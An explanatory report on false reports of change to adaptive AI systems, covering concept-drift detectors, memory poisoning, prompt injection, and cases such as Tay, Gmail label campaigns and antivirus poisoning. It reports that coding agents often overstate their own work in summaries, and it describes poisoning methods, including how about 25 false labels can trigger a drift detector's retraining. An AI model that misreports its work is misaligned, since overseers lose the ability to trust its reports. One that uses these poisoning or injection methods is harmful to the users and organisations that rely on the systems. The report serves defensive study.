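# Misleading reports of change and the AI systems that adapt to them

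## What is a misleading report of change, and why does it matter to an adaptive system?

A misleading report of change is a message that gives an AI system a false picture of whether or how the world has changed. For example, an assistant might pay a company's invoices and keep each supplier's bank details on file. Someone then emails in a supplier's name to say that the firm has moved banks and to give a new account number. The report may be true, a clerk at the supplier may have copied the wrong number, or a thief may have written the email. The wording can be the same in all three cases, so the assistant cannot tell which it is by reading the email more carefully. If it saves the number, every later payment to that supplier will go to that account.

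People have been falling for thieves' false reports of change for years. Report Fraud's *Mandate fraud*, a guidance page from the UK police, describes criminals who email a business, usually posing as a company it already deals with, and announce new bank details. IC3, the FBI's internet crime complaint centre, puts 2025 losses from this kind of fraud, also called business email compromise, at $3 billion. In one case in the New Zealand Serious Fraud Office's *Mandate fraud*, fraudsters copied a Chinese supplier's email signature, used a very similar address and sent fake invoices just when the customer was expecting real ones. The customer lost over $300,000. These figures show that the lie makes money when the victims are human, but they don't measure how often an AI assistant would act on it.

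An adaptive system is an AI system whose weights, settings or stored memory change after release in response to what it receives. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the more usual arrangement, in which a model does not learn while people are talking to it, so a government safety institute can test a fixed object and rely on the result until the next release. An adaptive system tested in March has changed by the time it is paying invoices in June, and part of the change may come from what strangers wrote to it.

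A report is a statement, label, rating or complaint from a person, an organisation or another AI system, as opposed to something the system measured for itself. The reporter is whoever sends it. An update is a change to the system that outlasts the exchange that caused it. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, draw the same line for AI agents (models that act through tools): a change counts only if it has a persistent effect on the agent's behaviour, and following an instruction once does not. They write such a change as

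f(Π, τ, r) = Π′

where Π is the agent as it stands, τ is the record of what it observed and did, r is the feedback on its work, and Π′ is the agent afterwards. The supplier's email enters through τ and a user's rating through r. The formula has no term for whether either one is true. Gao and colleagues also require some self-initiated learning, which would leave out a spam filter that engineers retrain every night. A false report can damage that filter just as well, so the wider definition is the useful one.

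### Real and virtual drift

Systems adapt because the world changes, and a model trained on last year's data can be wrong about this year's. Concept drift is a change over time in the relation a model has learned between inputs and correct answers. For example, the input X might be an invoice from a given supplier, and the correct answer Y the account to pay. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) defines real drift as a change in P(Y | X), the probability of each answer given the input, and virtual drift as a change in P(X), the mix of inputs.

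When the supplier moves banks, the same invoice must be paid to a different account, which is real drift. Most research on drift concerns whole streams of data, but the same logic applies when the answer changes for a single input. When invoices double in December or arrive in a new layout, the right account for each stays the same, so the drift is virtual. Both kinds can happen at once. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) includes a mixed case in which wholly new inputs appear while the answers to some familiar ones change. An example would be a merger that brings in foreign invoices and also moves a few old suppliers to new accounts.

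How much the system should change depends on whether the drift is virtual or real. After virtual drift, earlier knowledge may remain valid, according to *Tackling Virtual and Real Concept Drifts* (2021), because the true boundaries between answers have not moved. After real drift, the old boundary is obsolete and, according to *McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2017), the model must adapt. A colleague who sees many unusual invoices and reports that the payment rules have changed, when they have not, has mistaken virtual drift for real drift and sent a misleading report in good faith.

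A system can look for virtual drift on its own by comparing this month's inputs with last month's. Real drift is harder to detect because it shows up only against correct answers, which someone has to supply. For an invoice assistant, they come from a supplier, a colleague or a bank. So the system usually has to trust someone else's report of the kind of change that most requires an update. Automatic drift detectors, which signal when a model needs retraining, have the same problem when their labels come from people.

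### Where an update can land

In *Continual learning for AI agents*, Chase (2026) separates three layers at which an agent can learn: the model, the harness (the code, tools and standing instructions around the model) and the context, often called memory. These layers correspond roughly to weights, settings and stored memory, and a false update does different damage in each.

Weights are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Developers mostly train one model for a whole product, as Chase notes, so an update to the weights reaches everyone who uses it. The update lasts until later training overwrites it or someone restores an older copy. Updates can also be fast. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from user interactions, turns them into reward signals and produces a new version of its model every five hours. Cursor's product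 is specialised, and according to Lawfare, no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use the way a brain does as of early 2026. But if an invoice vendor trained its shared model on customers' corrections, one customer's wrong corrections could affect payments at other companies that use the model.

Settings are values and rules outside the model, such as the sum above which the assistant must ask a human for approval. A changed setting stays in force until someone changes it again, and it applies to every copy of the system that uses it, whether at one company or across all of the vendor's customers. For example, a false report that invoice fraud has fallen could lead the assistant to raise its approval limit, which would reduce scrutiny of payments to every supplier.

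The new account number itself would be stored in memory. Memory most often belongs to one user, team or organisation, although some agents keep a single memory that shapes the whole agent. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes short-term memory, which disappears when the session ends, from long-term memory, which the agent retrieves in later sessions without verifying where an entry came from. An attacker therefore needs only one successful write. The entry affects fewer people than a change to the weights would, but it can remain for months, until an accountant or an angry supplier finds it.

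### Four outcomes

Either the world changed in the way the reporter claims or it did not, and either the system updates or it does not.

| | The system updates | The system does not update |
|---|---|---|
| **The world changed as reported** | Correct update: the supplier receives its money at the new account | Missed update: payments keep going to the old account |
| **The world did not change as reported** | False update: payments go to a thief, or to a mistyped number | Correct refusal: payments continue as before |

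False updates get more news coverage, but missed updates can cost as much. When an assistant accepts a thief's bank details as a supplier's, the money is lost, the genuine supplier goes unpaid, and the next invoice repeats the loss because the assistant now treats the thief's account as the right one. When it misses a real change, payments bounce off a closed account, the supplier charges late fees or stops delivering, and staff start paying by hand because they no longer trust the assistant. Never changing bank details would stop every thief who wrote to the assistant, but it would also fail every supplier that moved banks. How to weigh the two errors depends on how common and how costly each one is.

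Both errors can happen at once. Suppose the supplier really is changing banks, and a thief who has learned of it sends a notice first, giving a different account number. The assistant then switches to the thief's account, which is a false update, and misses the true update to the supplier's new account.

A false report that nothing has changed also counts as a misleading report of change, because it makes a system miss a real update. Suppose a supplier writes that it has lost control of its old account and opened a new one. The thief who controls the old account then writes to say that the last message should be ignored and the details are the same. An assistant that accepts this keeps paying the thief, and its records show no change for an auditor to query.

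*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes a similar trick played on a network monitor, which learned what normal traffic looked like and flagged departures from it. Playing the attacker, the researchers added extra traffic, called chaff, along one route while the monitor was learning. The monitor came to treat large swings on that route as normal and missed the flood of hostile traffic that followed. When the researchers increased the chaff by 5 or 15 per cent each week, the share of missed attacks rose significantly within a few weeks. At 1 or 2 per cent, the same result took many weeks, but the poisoning was harder to detect. Chaff is a borderline case of a report, because the monitor measured the traffic itself, but it has the same effect as a false assurance that all is normal.

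### Neighbouring problems

A faulty sensor can also give a system a false picture. If the assistant's scanner reads a 3 as an 8, the stored number is wrong, but nobody reported anything. Engineers can test the scanner on documents whose contents they know, then find and repair the fault. They can't calibrate a supplier this way, and a thief, unlike a broken scanner, will change his methods to get round a new check.

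Some inputs are crafted to fool a model that stays fixed. A spammer who disguises telltale words, for example, gets one message past the filter without changing the filter. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) calls this an exploratory attack and contrasts it with a causative attack, in which the adversary influences the training data and so alters what the system learns. A deliberate false report to an adaptive system is causative, so the damage continues after the report itself.

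People most easily confuse false reports with prompt injection, which means placing text in an email, web page or document so that a language model treats it as an instruction. *A2AS* (2025) describes a version of the supplier example that uses prompt injection. An attacker hides an instruction in a legitimate-looking invoice, which makes the assistant replace the vendor's account number with the attacker's. In the opening example, the writer of the fraudulent email asserts that the account has changed but doesn't tell the assistant to replace the number. An assistant doing its job properly concludes from the email that it should.

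*Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) shows how far a bare assertion can sway a coding agent choosing between two software packages. One package's publisher had written in its description that the rival package was "frozen upstream" and that their own was its maintained successor. The claim was false, and the registry's data was evidence against it. In the paper's worked example, the rival's latest release was fourteen months newer, and it had sixty-nine times the weekly downloads. Without defences, the agent chose the falsely promoted package in all 72 test pairs. Results for other models ranged from no successes to almost total success, and across thirteen further agents the false claim won 50.7% of decisions. Louck and colleagues also reviewed twelve published defences and found none that separates such a claim from ordinary marketing. Defences that look for hidden instructions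 can't detect the claim because it contains none. The experiment measured a single choice and did not test whether the agent would store the false claim and use it again.

Both injected instructions and false assertions can have lasting effects on an agent. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) distinguishes instructions that request a one-off action from those that tell the agent to save a rule for future tasks. Dash and colleagues describe an attack that needs no command, in which someone makes fabricated information look worth remembering and the agent saves it because it seems relevant. The original text may be long out of view by the time the saved information does harm. *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (2026) makes this the main contrast with ordinary prompt injection, in that the later question is clean and the corrupted content comes from the agent's own memory.

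### Error, self-interest and sabotage

Misleading reports come from people with different aims. The clerk who copies the wrong number makes an honest error and will help correct it once somebody notices. The publisher in the package experiment has an interest in the outcome and acts on it openly, under a real name and through the proper route. A saboteur wants the system itself to fail. These categories can overlap. Huang and colleagues give the example of an unscrupulous business owner who mis-trains a competitor's spam filter so that it blocks customers' orders, which is both sabotage and self-interest.

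The assistant sees none of this in the email, but the motive affects what happens next. If the account number was mistyped, it will often belong to nobody, and the payment will come back. A thief will supply a working account number and try another story if the first one fails.

### The question from 2006

Barreno and colleagues were writing about software that learns to detect intrusions in computer networks, and asked whether an adversary could "mis-train" it. They were most worried about online learners, which train continuously. Because such a system keeps changing, an adversary has the chance to shape the change, and may do so gradually enough to escape notice. They cite a result by Michael Kearns and Ming Li that a learner can in general keep its error rate below ε only if an adversary controls less than ε/(1 + ε) of its training data. For a 1% error rate, that is just under 1% of the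 data.

They also put the conflict between false and missed updates into one formula. The learner picks the model f that minimises

Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λJ(f)

The first part measures how badly f fits the data it has received. J(f) penalizes models that are complicated or that seemed unlikely beforehand, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. A large λ makes the model respond less to false data but also less to true data, while a small λ makes it respond more to both. No value of λ removes the problem, because the formula treats honest and dishonest data alike.

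Barreno and colleagues then calculated how many malicious points an attacker needs to mis-train a simple detector. The detector draws a ball of fixed radius around the average of its past data, flags whatever falls outside, and retrains on whatever falls inside. The attacker repeatedly sends points on the edge of the ball, in the direction of the point they want accepted. Each one moves the centre that way, but it also joins the average, so later points move the centre less. If the detector starts with N legitimate points, shifting the centre by D radii takes at least N(e^D − 1) malicious ones. With 1,000 legitimate points, the minimum is about 1,700 for one radius and 6,400 for two, even if the attacker knows everything about the detector and supplies all of its new data.

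There, past experience limits the effect of a new report. The invoice assistant's memory has no such limit, because it holds only one account number per supplier, and a single email can replace that number however many invoices the assistant has paid correctly before.

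## Who sends misleading reports, and what has happened when systems acted on them?

The people who might send the invoice assistant a wrong account number differ in their access as well as their motives. Access affects how many reports they can send, how much they know about the target, and whether anyone checks reports sent through their channel (the route a report takes, such as email, a rating button or a data feed between companies).

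| Reporter | Motive | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Careless user | None, the report is an honest mistake | An ordinary account or email address |
| Someone who gains from the update | Money, customers or a quieter street | Usually any channel open to the public |
| Rival | Damage to a competitor | Complaint forms and ratings, or data that an industry shares |
| Organised group | Profit, politics or amusement | Many accounts at once |
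| Insider | Anything from a grudge to fraud | Trusted channels and knowledge of how the organisation works |
| AI agent reporting on its own work | No motive needed, since errors can come from its training | The record that people and other agents rely on |

The rows overlap. The supplier's clerk, for example, is also an insider by the definition in *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026). That paper, an experiment in poisoning agents' memory, counts vendors and contractors as insiders alongside employees, because anyone who knows colleagues' names and current projects can write a more convincing lie.

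Guessing who sent a report from who benefits is also risky. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview that draws on Google's defences against abuse, describes attackers who added fake likes to other people's legitimate posts. Some did it to cover their tracks, and others to get Google to punish the innocent owners.

### False traffic jams

During road works near Timothy Connor's home in Takoma Park, Maryland, navigation apps such as Waze helped send several hundred extra cars an hour down his street. To keep them away, Connor, an engineer, used Waze every rush hour to report a wreck, a speed trap or some other blockage that didn't exist, according to the Daily Herald's *Traffic-weary homeowners and Waze are at war, again*. "It didn't do much," he said, and within two weeks his reports had stopped appearing on the map.

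Waze officials said that the app can tell when a person reporting a jam isn't moving, and that other drivers soon contradict a false accident report. The company has an interest in saying so, but Connor's experience is consistent with the claim. In the Los Angeles area, neighbours had several people file the same false report to make it more believable, and Waze said this could not fool the system for long either.

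Connor's city councilman honestly reported the official detour by phoning Google and using the apps' feedback feature, but the cars kept coming. If Google never added the detour to its map, this was a missed update.

In 2020, the artist Simon Weckert tricked Google Maps into showing traffic jams that didn't exist. He had someone pull a cart through Berlin with 99 phones in it, each with its own SIM card and each running the app's navigation. Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020) explains that Google Maps counted the phones as slow-moving drivers and turned green streets red. As with the chaff in the network experiment, the measurements were real but the conclusion drawn from them was wrong. The trick worked only while the cart was moving along an empty street. If a single car drove past at normal speed, the map showed normal traffic. The public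 found out because Weckert posted a video. Nearby drivers might have taken a longer route, but Android Authority reports no actual harm.

Both apps reacted only temporarily. A live traffic map shows current conditions, so data from the next few drivers replaces a false report. The invoice assistant has no similar stream of new data to correct an account number it has stored.

### Crowds that try to teach a system

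Microsoft's chatbot Tay is probably the most famous case of users corrupting a system that learns, but the evidence that it learned anything lasting is weak. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter and two messaging services on 23 March 2016, to chat in the style of a young American. The users' messages served as the reports, since Tay was supposed to treat them as examples of how people talk. Within hours it was posting racist remarks and denying the Holocaust, and Microsoft took it offline that evening. In its first statement, quoted by Ingram (2016) in Fortune, the company linked the problem to learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate."

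The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) reconstructed the day from tweets and threads on 4chan, an anonymous message board whose users had set out to provoke Tay. For almost six hours they had little success. At about 16:50, someone discovered that Tay would repeat whatever followed the words "repeat after me", and five minutes later instructions were on 4chan.

The blogger first wrote that text planted this way entered Tay's vocabulary and reappeared in later conversations, but he withdrew the claim after looking for an example and finding none. Tay may still have learned lasting habits from users, because some offensive posts apparently came without the command and the blogger never saw Tay's code. But if the command explains the worst posts, Tay was mostly responding to individual messages without lasting change, and the harm came from single posts that users took screenshots of and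 shared.

A much smaller case is better evidence of lasting change. Exploring Possibility Space quotes a developer whose chatbot turned "casually racist" a day or two after he switched it on. He went through the logs and traced the remarks to one particularly hostile user. He left the bot running to see whether the remarks would stop, and months later they were rarer but hadn't stopped. This is one pseudonymous comment on a web forum, so it is weak evidence, but it identifies a source and an effect that lasted.

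Spammers have tried to mislead Gmail's filter on a far larger scale. Users can correct the filter by marking a message as "not spam". Bursztein says some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report huge numbers of their own messages this way, and he counts at least four large campaigns between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. The groups wanted a lasting shift in the filter's learned boundary between spam and legitimate mail, so that their later messages would reach other people's inboxes. Bursztein doesn't say whether any campaign changed the filter or harmed anyone.

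Crowds also use ratings to harm their targets. Bursztein reports that in 2017 a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its ranking in the app stores. He also shows a black-market post about using Google to get rid of a competitor.

### Antivirus companies that copied one another

Competing antivirus companies had far better access to each other's systems than any spammer has to Gmail, because they shared data on purpose. They licensed each other's detection engines, swapped samples of malicious software and sent suspicious files to VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts on files and passes them to security companies. This sharing meant that one company's discovery could protect every company's customers, but also that its mistakes could spread to the others.

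In January 2010 Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow antivirus company, presented a test of how widely antivirus companies copied one another's verdicts. VirusTotal received ten harmless files and a false report that Kaspersky considered them malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies were calling the files dangerous. iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, which carries a 2015 Reuters investigation, says Kaspersky made the files, while KrebsOnSecurity (2015) says a German computer magazine did. Either way, a statement without evidence from a respected source changed what other companies' products would block, and such a change lasts until somebody withdraws it. The files were made for the test, so no customer lost anything.

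Misleading reports can spread even when nobody lies. Boris Sharov, the head of the rival firm Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity about a similar test in which his company sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and said openly that they were clean. Seven antivirus products still flagged them. A week later half of the products did, although Dr.Web had never flagged them. Sharov thinks some companies made an honest mistake and others copied it. This is a competitor's recollection of a test more than three years old, and several companies could have made the same mistake independently. Still, the increase within a single week looks like copying.

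Some readers of the article defended the practice. One pointed out that more than 100,000 new samples arrive every day, too many for any company to analyse, and that ignoring rivals' verdicts would let more malware through to customers.

In Reuters' main and more serious allegation, two anonymous former employees said Kaspersky had spent more than ten years secretly tricking rivals into flagging good files. They described engineers adding malicious code to a common piece of software and sending the result anonymously to VirusTotal. Kaspersky denied this and said an unknown party had tricked it in the same way in November 2012, causing it to misclassify files from the gaming platform Steam and two internet companies. Sharov also doubted that Kaspersky would have attacked its rivals deliberately.

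In March 2013 many customers called Microsoft because its antivirus program had quarantined a piece of printer software. Dennis Batchelder, who ran the company's anti-malware research, told Reuters that he needed about six hours to find the cause. Someone unknown had put bad code into a legitimate printer file. Microsoft had correctly ruled the altered file malicious, but its program then wrongly applied that verdict to the original because the two files were nearly identical.

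Over the following months his team found thousands of other harmless files that someone had altered to look malicious. AVG, another antivirus company, described waves of such samples about four times a year for roughly four years. Batchelder told his staff not to look for the culprit, and Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer file. The attack and the harm are well established, but the claim that a rival was responsible is still a guess.

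### Thieves with a new email address

The closest real parallel to the fraudulent supplier involved Instagram's AI-assisted support tool in 2026. People who had lost access to their accounts could ask the tool to email them a password reset link. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter from Instagram's owner to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that the system failed to check whether the email address a person gave was the one on file. Thieves gave their own addresses, received the links and took over accounts without two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

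Meta put the number of people affected at 20,225 in a filing in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). SecurityWeek notes that this is an upper limit, because some people who logged in after a reset may have been the real owners. It also mentions reports that hackers sold some high-profile accounts. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the hacked Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and a senior Space Force official briefly showed pro-Iranian images.

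According to the filing, the breach happened on 17 April and Meta discovered it on 31 May, more than six weeks later. Meta's letter doesn't explain how the company noticed, but instructions for the trick were spreading on the messaging service Telegram that day. Meta then switched off the tool, cancelled the outstanding links and made affected users reset their passwords.

It is debatable whether an AI system was deceived here. Torres and colleagues cite the incidents with Meta's support agents as evidence that such agents are easy to manipulate with false information. Meta maintains that the tool worked as intended and blames a bug in separate code. On either account, nothing compared the new address with the old one, a check that would have stopped the thieves however persuasive they were. The thieves changed passwords but did not change the model, and the password changes lasted until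 the owner or Meta reversed them.

### Companies that write themselves into memory

Many websites now have a "Summarize with AI" button. Clicking it opens the visitor's AI assistant with a request to summarise the page already filled in. Some companies have added a second request, and Microsoft (2026) gives examples in which they ask the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source for future conversations. This text arrives where the user's own words would go, so an assistant that stores it will treat it as the user's preference.

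Microsoft's security researchers looked through links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All 31 were real businesses, including one that sells security products. The companies needed little skill because free software generates the buttons. Its makers advertise it as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

Most of the prompts are instructions, so this is prompt injection. The most aggressive ones also planted paragraphs of sales copy as facts about the product. A stored entry lasts until the user finds and deletes it. It might also help strangers the company never meant to help. Microsoft warns that if an assistant trusts everything on a site, it may also trust what they write in the comments.

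Microsoft's study is good evidence that ordinary companies are trying this, but it gives no figure for how often an assistant saved the request. Microsoft says that results varied by product and over time. Its examples of harm, such as a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions because of a slanted recommendation, are hypothetical.

### AI agents as reporters

People or companies supplied the false information in all these cases, but AI systems now also write many reports of change. A coding agent typically finishes changing a program by summarizing what it did, and the developer may read only that summary before accepting the work. An agent that continues the job later may have only the summary to work from.

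Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, measured how accurately coding agents report their own work. They randomly chose 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, and took at most one work report from each. After removing unsuitable reports, they had 435. One researcher compared each report with the log of what the agent had done up to that point, and a second verified the judgements. They called a claim unfaithful if the log contradicted it or did not fully support it.

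Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more. Some of the claims may have been true by luck, since the definition of "unfaithful" includes anything the agent had no grounds to assert. The developers chose to publish their logs, which came from public projects, so the percentage may not hold inside companies. Yang and colleagues describe it as a finding about their sample, not an estimate for all coding agents.

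The researchers separately analysed 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. One agent falsely reported that a repaired program was "deployed and healthy" when the health check belonged to the previous version and the new one hadn't started. Agents that made false claims had often done real work too. One passed 225 tests, but sent the result to the wrong place and reported "Done".

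Another agent made what would be an honest mistake in a person. It added four items to a list of six pending tasks and wrote that the total had gone from 6 to 14. The wrong number went into a file that tracks the project's state, where later sessions could have relied on it. The error did little harm because the user asked why the total had jumped so much, and the agent recounted, found ten and corrected the file.

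Correcting an unfaithful claim took a median of three further messages from the user and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent time. The averages were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. These figures cover only claims that somebody challenged, and the researchers did not trace unchallenged claims into later work.

Why agents overstate their results is less clear. Yang and colleagues cite, but did not test, a suggestion that training rewards working code and claims of success more readily than accurate reporting, which is harder to score. If it is right, an agent's errors will tend to overstate its results, unlike a tired clerk's typing errors, which are as likely to go one way as the other.

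The researchers also built a checker from GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, which compares each claim with the agent's log. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were right. When given only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims, the same model caught 60%, and 79% of its alarms were right. Some of the checker's mistakes came from excessive caution. In one case, it flagged a claim that an installation had created a file because nobody had looked at the file afterwards. Installations of that kind normally create one. A system that rejected every report on such grounds would miss real changes.

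### What the public record leaves out

Most of these cases came to light because somebody wanted attention or because the damage was obvious. Weckert posted a video and Kaspersky gave a presentation. Printers stopped working, and the Obama White House's account filled with pro-Iranian images. Nobody has a reason to disclose a false report that quietly earns its sender money. Even when a customer notices a wrong result, the cause may remain unknown. Security executives told Reuters that the damage from doctored files was hard to assess because antivirus programs flag good files for many other reasons.

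Companies also see far more than they publish. Google disclosed four campaigns against Gmail's filter but not their results. Meta's figures are public because American states require notices when a breach may have exposed personal information, and a spam filter that had learned to misclassify email would not normally require one. None of the cases involves a proven false report from an employee, but that may reflect how companies handle such reports more than how rare they are.

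Cases where a system ignored a true report are even harder to find, because no one files a notice about them and the person who sent the report may never learn why nothing happened. The Takoma Park detour is on record only because a journalist was writing about the false reports on the same street.

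## How can false data set off an automatic retraining?

When spammers mark their own messages "not spam", each false label may slightly shift how a filter classifies mail. The effect can be much larger if a program decides when to retrain the filter. A burst of false labels can resemble a sudden, real change in the mail, so the program may discard a good filter and train a new one on the spammers' data.

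### From a label to a new model

For example, a spam filter might predict whether each incoming message is spam and later receive a label, such as when the user moves the message to another folder. A drift detector compares the labels with the predictions to track the error rate. If the rate rises, the detector gives a warning, and the system starts saving new messages and their labels in a buffer. If the rate then falls back, the system treats the warning as false and keeps the old filter. If the rate rises further, the detector raises an alarm, and the system replaces the old filter with one trained only on the buffered messages.

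Gama, Medas and colleagues described this cycle in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004), which introduced one of the first and most popular detectors, the Drift Detection Method (DDM). After n items with an error rate of p, DDM calculates

s = √(p(1 − p)/n)

This is the standard deviation of the error rate, or how far the rate tends to stray by chance, and it shrinks as n grows. DDM also stores p_min and s_min, the values of p and s from when p + s was lowest. It gives a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2·s_min and signals drift when p + s reaches p_min + 3·s_min.

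Keeping an old model can be worse than discarding it. In one test by Gama and colleagues, the correct answers reversed from one block of 1,000 items to the next. A neural network without the DDM detector ended with an error rate of 48.9%, about as bad as random guessing, while the same kind of network with DDM ended at 1.9%. On real data from an Australian electricity market, a decision tree that learned from all the past data got 18.7% of the last day's price movements wrong, compared with 10.4% when DDM selected its training data. The simplest model they tried, a perceptron, gained little from DDM and sometimes did slightly worse. None of the tests included deliberately false labels.

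### What 25 false labels can do

Suppose the spam filter has handled 1,000 messages and got 10% of them wrong. Then s is about 0.95 percentage points, so the warning level is about 11.9% and the alarm level about 12.8%. Spammers send messages to accounts they control and mark them "not spam" whenever the filter catches them. Say half of all new labels are false and count as errors, while the other half agree with the filter.

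The warning comes after 24 new messages and the alarm after 49. When the alarm comes, the error rate has risen only to 11.9%, but adding s takes the total past 12.8%. If the filter also keeps making its usual 10% of mistakes on the honest messages, the alarm comes after 43. Either way, about 25 false labels, just over 2% of all the messages the filter has seen, are enough to set off the alarm.

The false labels trigger the alarm and also end up in the buffer used for retraining. Only about 25 messages arrived between the warning and the alarm, and half of them have false labels. The new filter learns only from these messages, not from the 1,000 earlier ones. An engineer could require a larger buffer or test the new filter before releasing it, but the basic rule includes neither safeguard.

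A longer history helps less than one might expect. Since s barely changes during a short attack, the error rate has to rise by about 2·s_min to set off the alarm. If q is the error rate among the new items, the number of new items needed is roughly

m ≈ 2√(n·p(1 − p)) / (q − p)

With 1,000 past messages, this gives 47 false labels, close to the exact answer of 49. With 10,000 it gives 150, so a history ten times as long requires only about three times as many. By contrast, in the simple intrusion detector that Barreno and colleagues analysed, the number of malicious points grew in direct proportion to the number of legitimate ones.

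Another popular detector, ADWIN (short for adaptive windowing), compares an older window of data with a newer one and signals drift when their averages differ by more than a threshold, as Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) explain in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*. In the spam example, the error rate is 10% in the older window and 50% among the newest 49 messages. DDM's error rate over the whole history has moved by less than two points, while ADWIN's comparison can reveal a gap of 40 points. This makes ADWIN good at catching sudden real changes, but false labels can produce the same gap, and the thresholds in both methods guard only against chance variation. After the alarm, ADWIN drops the older data and keeps the newer data, about half of which is falsely labeled in this example.

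### Scattered false items and coherent false concepts

Korycki and Krawczyk use the term adversarial concept drift for false data that someone injects to imitate a real change or interfere with the response to one. They distinguish two kinds of attack. An instance-based attack scatters individual false items, such as mislabeled messages, through the stream. A concept-based attack adds many false items that form a believable pattern, such as hundreds of similar advertisements for pills, all labeled as legitimate.

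They say that scattered items "will not cause a false drift detection", though these items can slow or exaggerate the response to a real change. Coherent concepts can cause a false detection, and they can also misdirect or cancel the response to a real change.

The claim about scattered items depends on when they start. Suppose somebody begins flipping 5% of the labels at random after the first 1,000 messages. The filter's apparent error rate on new messages would rise from 10% to 14%. On average, DDM would give a warning after about 350 more messages and raise an alarm after about 1,150. But the damage would be much milder, because the buffer would hold about 800 messages and only 5% of their labels would be false. If the flipping had begun with the first message, the error rate would have been high all along and DDM would not raise an alarm.

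Scattered false labels can do more harm by hiding a real change. If 25% of labels have been wrong from the start, a filter that is really wrong 10% of the time appears to be wrong 30% of the time. If spammers then change their methods and the true error rate doubles to 20%, the apparent rate rises only to 35%. The false labels halve the visible change from 10 points to 5, and raise the increase needed for an alarm from 2.8 points to 4.3. With correct labels, DDM would detect this change after about 240 messages on average. With a quarter of the labels flipped, it would need about 2,400, and the filter would let the new spam through in the meantime.

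### Three kinds of harm

Korycki and Krawczyk describe three harms from false drift. One is needless retraining while nothing is changing, as in the example with 25 false labels. This retraining makes the model less accurate, uses computing time and can paralyse a system while it recovers. They suggest that a company might do this to a competitor that analyses the same stream.

False data can also arrive during a real change and contradict it. For example, if spammers have started sending fake delivery notices, they could mark those notices as legitimate just as honest users begin reporting them. The filter then gets contradictory labels and adapts more slowly, even when the honest users' labels outnumber the false ones.

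The third harm is wasted expert labelling. Few organisations can afford to have experts label everything, so many systems select the items that seem most informative, often because they look new. Coherent false data also look new, so they can be selected too. An expert may recognise all of them as fake, but by then the organisation has spent money and time on them, and examples of real change have waited to be labelled.

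Attackers may also want to keep files out of that queue. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, studied systems in which a detector ranks new files by how unusual they are and human analysts inspect the top of the list, usually 500 files. An attack succeeded only if the malware passed as harmless and stayed off the list. Against one detector, disguising the malware more heavily could make it look stranger and push it up the list. Adding more doctored files to the retraining data could also lower the attacker's success rate, because the detector learned to place such files further from ordinary harmless software.

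### An earlier detector that needed few labels

One response to the risk of false labels triggering an alarm is to rely less on labels. In *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) built on their earlier method, which counts the messages that fall in the region where the classifier has low confidence. A rise in that count suggests a change that will cause errors. Their newer system, Predict-Detect, is also designed for attackers who study the classifier before trying to get past it. It checks unlabelled data for signs of drift, and on average it needed labels for less than 6% of items.

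Their "adversarial drift" is different from a false report. The attacker changes his own behaviour to get past the classifier, like a spammer who rewrites his messages. His behaviour really has changed, so the filter ought to update. A spammer who presses "not spam" is trying to cause an update that ought not to happen. Using fewer labels gives him fewer chances to trigger an alarm, but it doesn't help the system detect false labels.

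### A detector that learns what to ignore

Korycki and Krawczyk tackled false drift directly with a detector based on a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to compress data and then reconstruct them. The network takes in an item's features and its label, passes them through a hidden layer and tries to reproduce them. If x and y are the original features and label, and x̃ and ỹ are the reconstructed ones, the error is

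R = √(Σ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)² + Σ(yₖ − ỹₖ)²)

A network that has learned the current state of the stream reconstructs familiar items well and unfamiliar ones badly. The detector averages the reconstruction error, R, over batches of 25 to 100 items and fits a line through recent averages to find the trend. It then uses the Granger causality test to check whether the trend up to one batch helps predict the trend at the next. If it doesn't, the detector signals drift.

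On its own, this network could learn from false data like any other model. Korycki and Krawczyk added two protections. One reduces the influence of items that produce unusually large errors during training. The other models the noise in each input and switches off inputs that look corrupted.

They tested the detector on twelve data streams of 1 million to 9.6 million items, six artificial and six real, including network traffic from attacks on household devices. For the scattered attacks, they flipped the labels of 5% to 25% of items, chosen at random. For the coherent attacks, they inserted 10 to 100 false concepts of 250 items each. Every detector controlled retraining for the same kind of decision tree. The five detectors used for comparison did not include DDM or ADWIN, but some were closely related to them.

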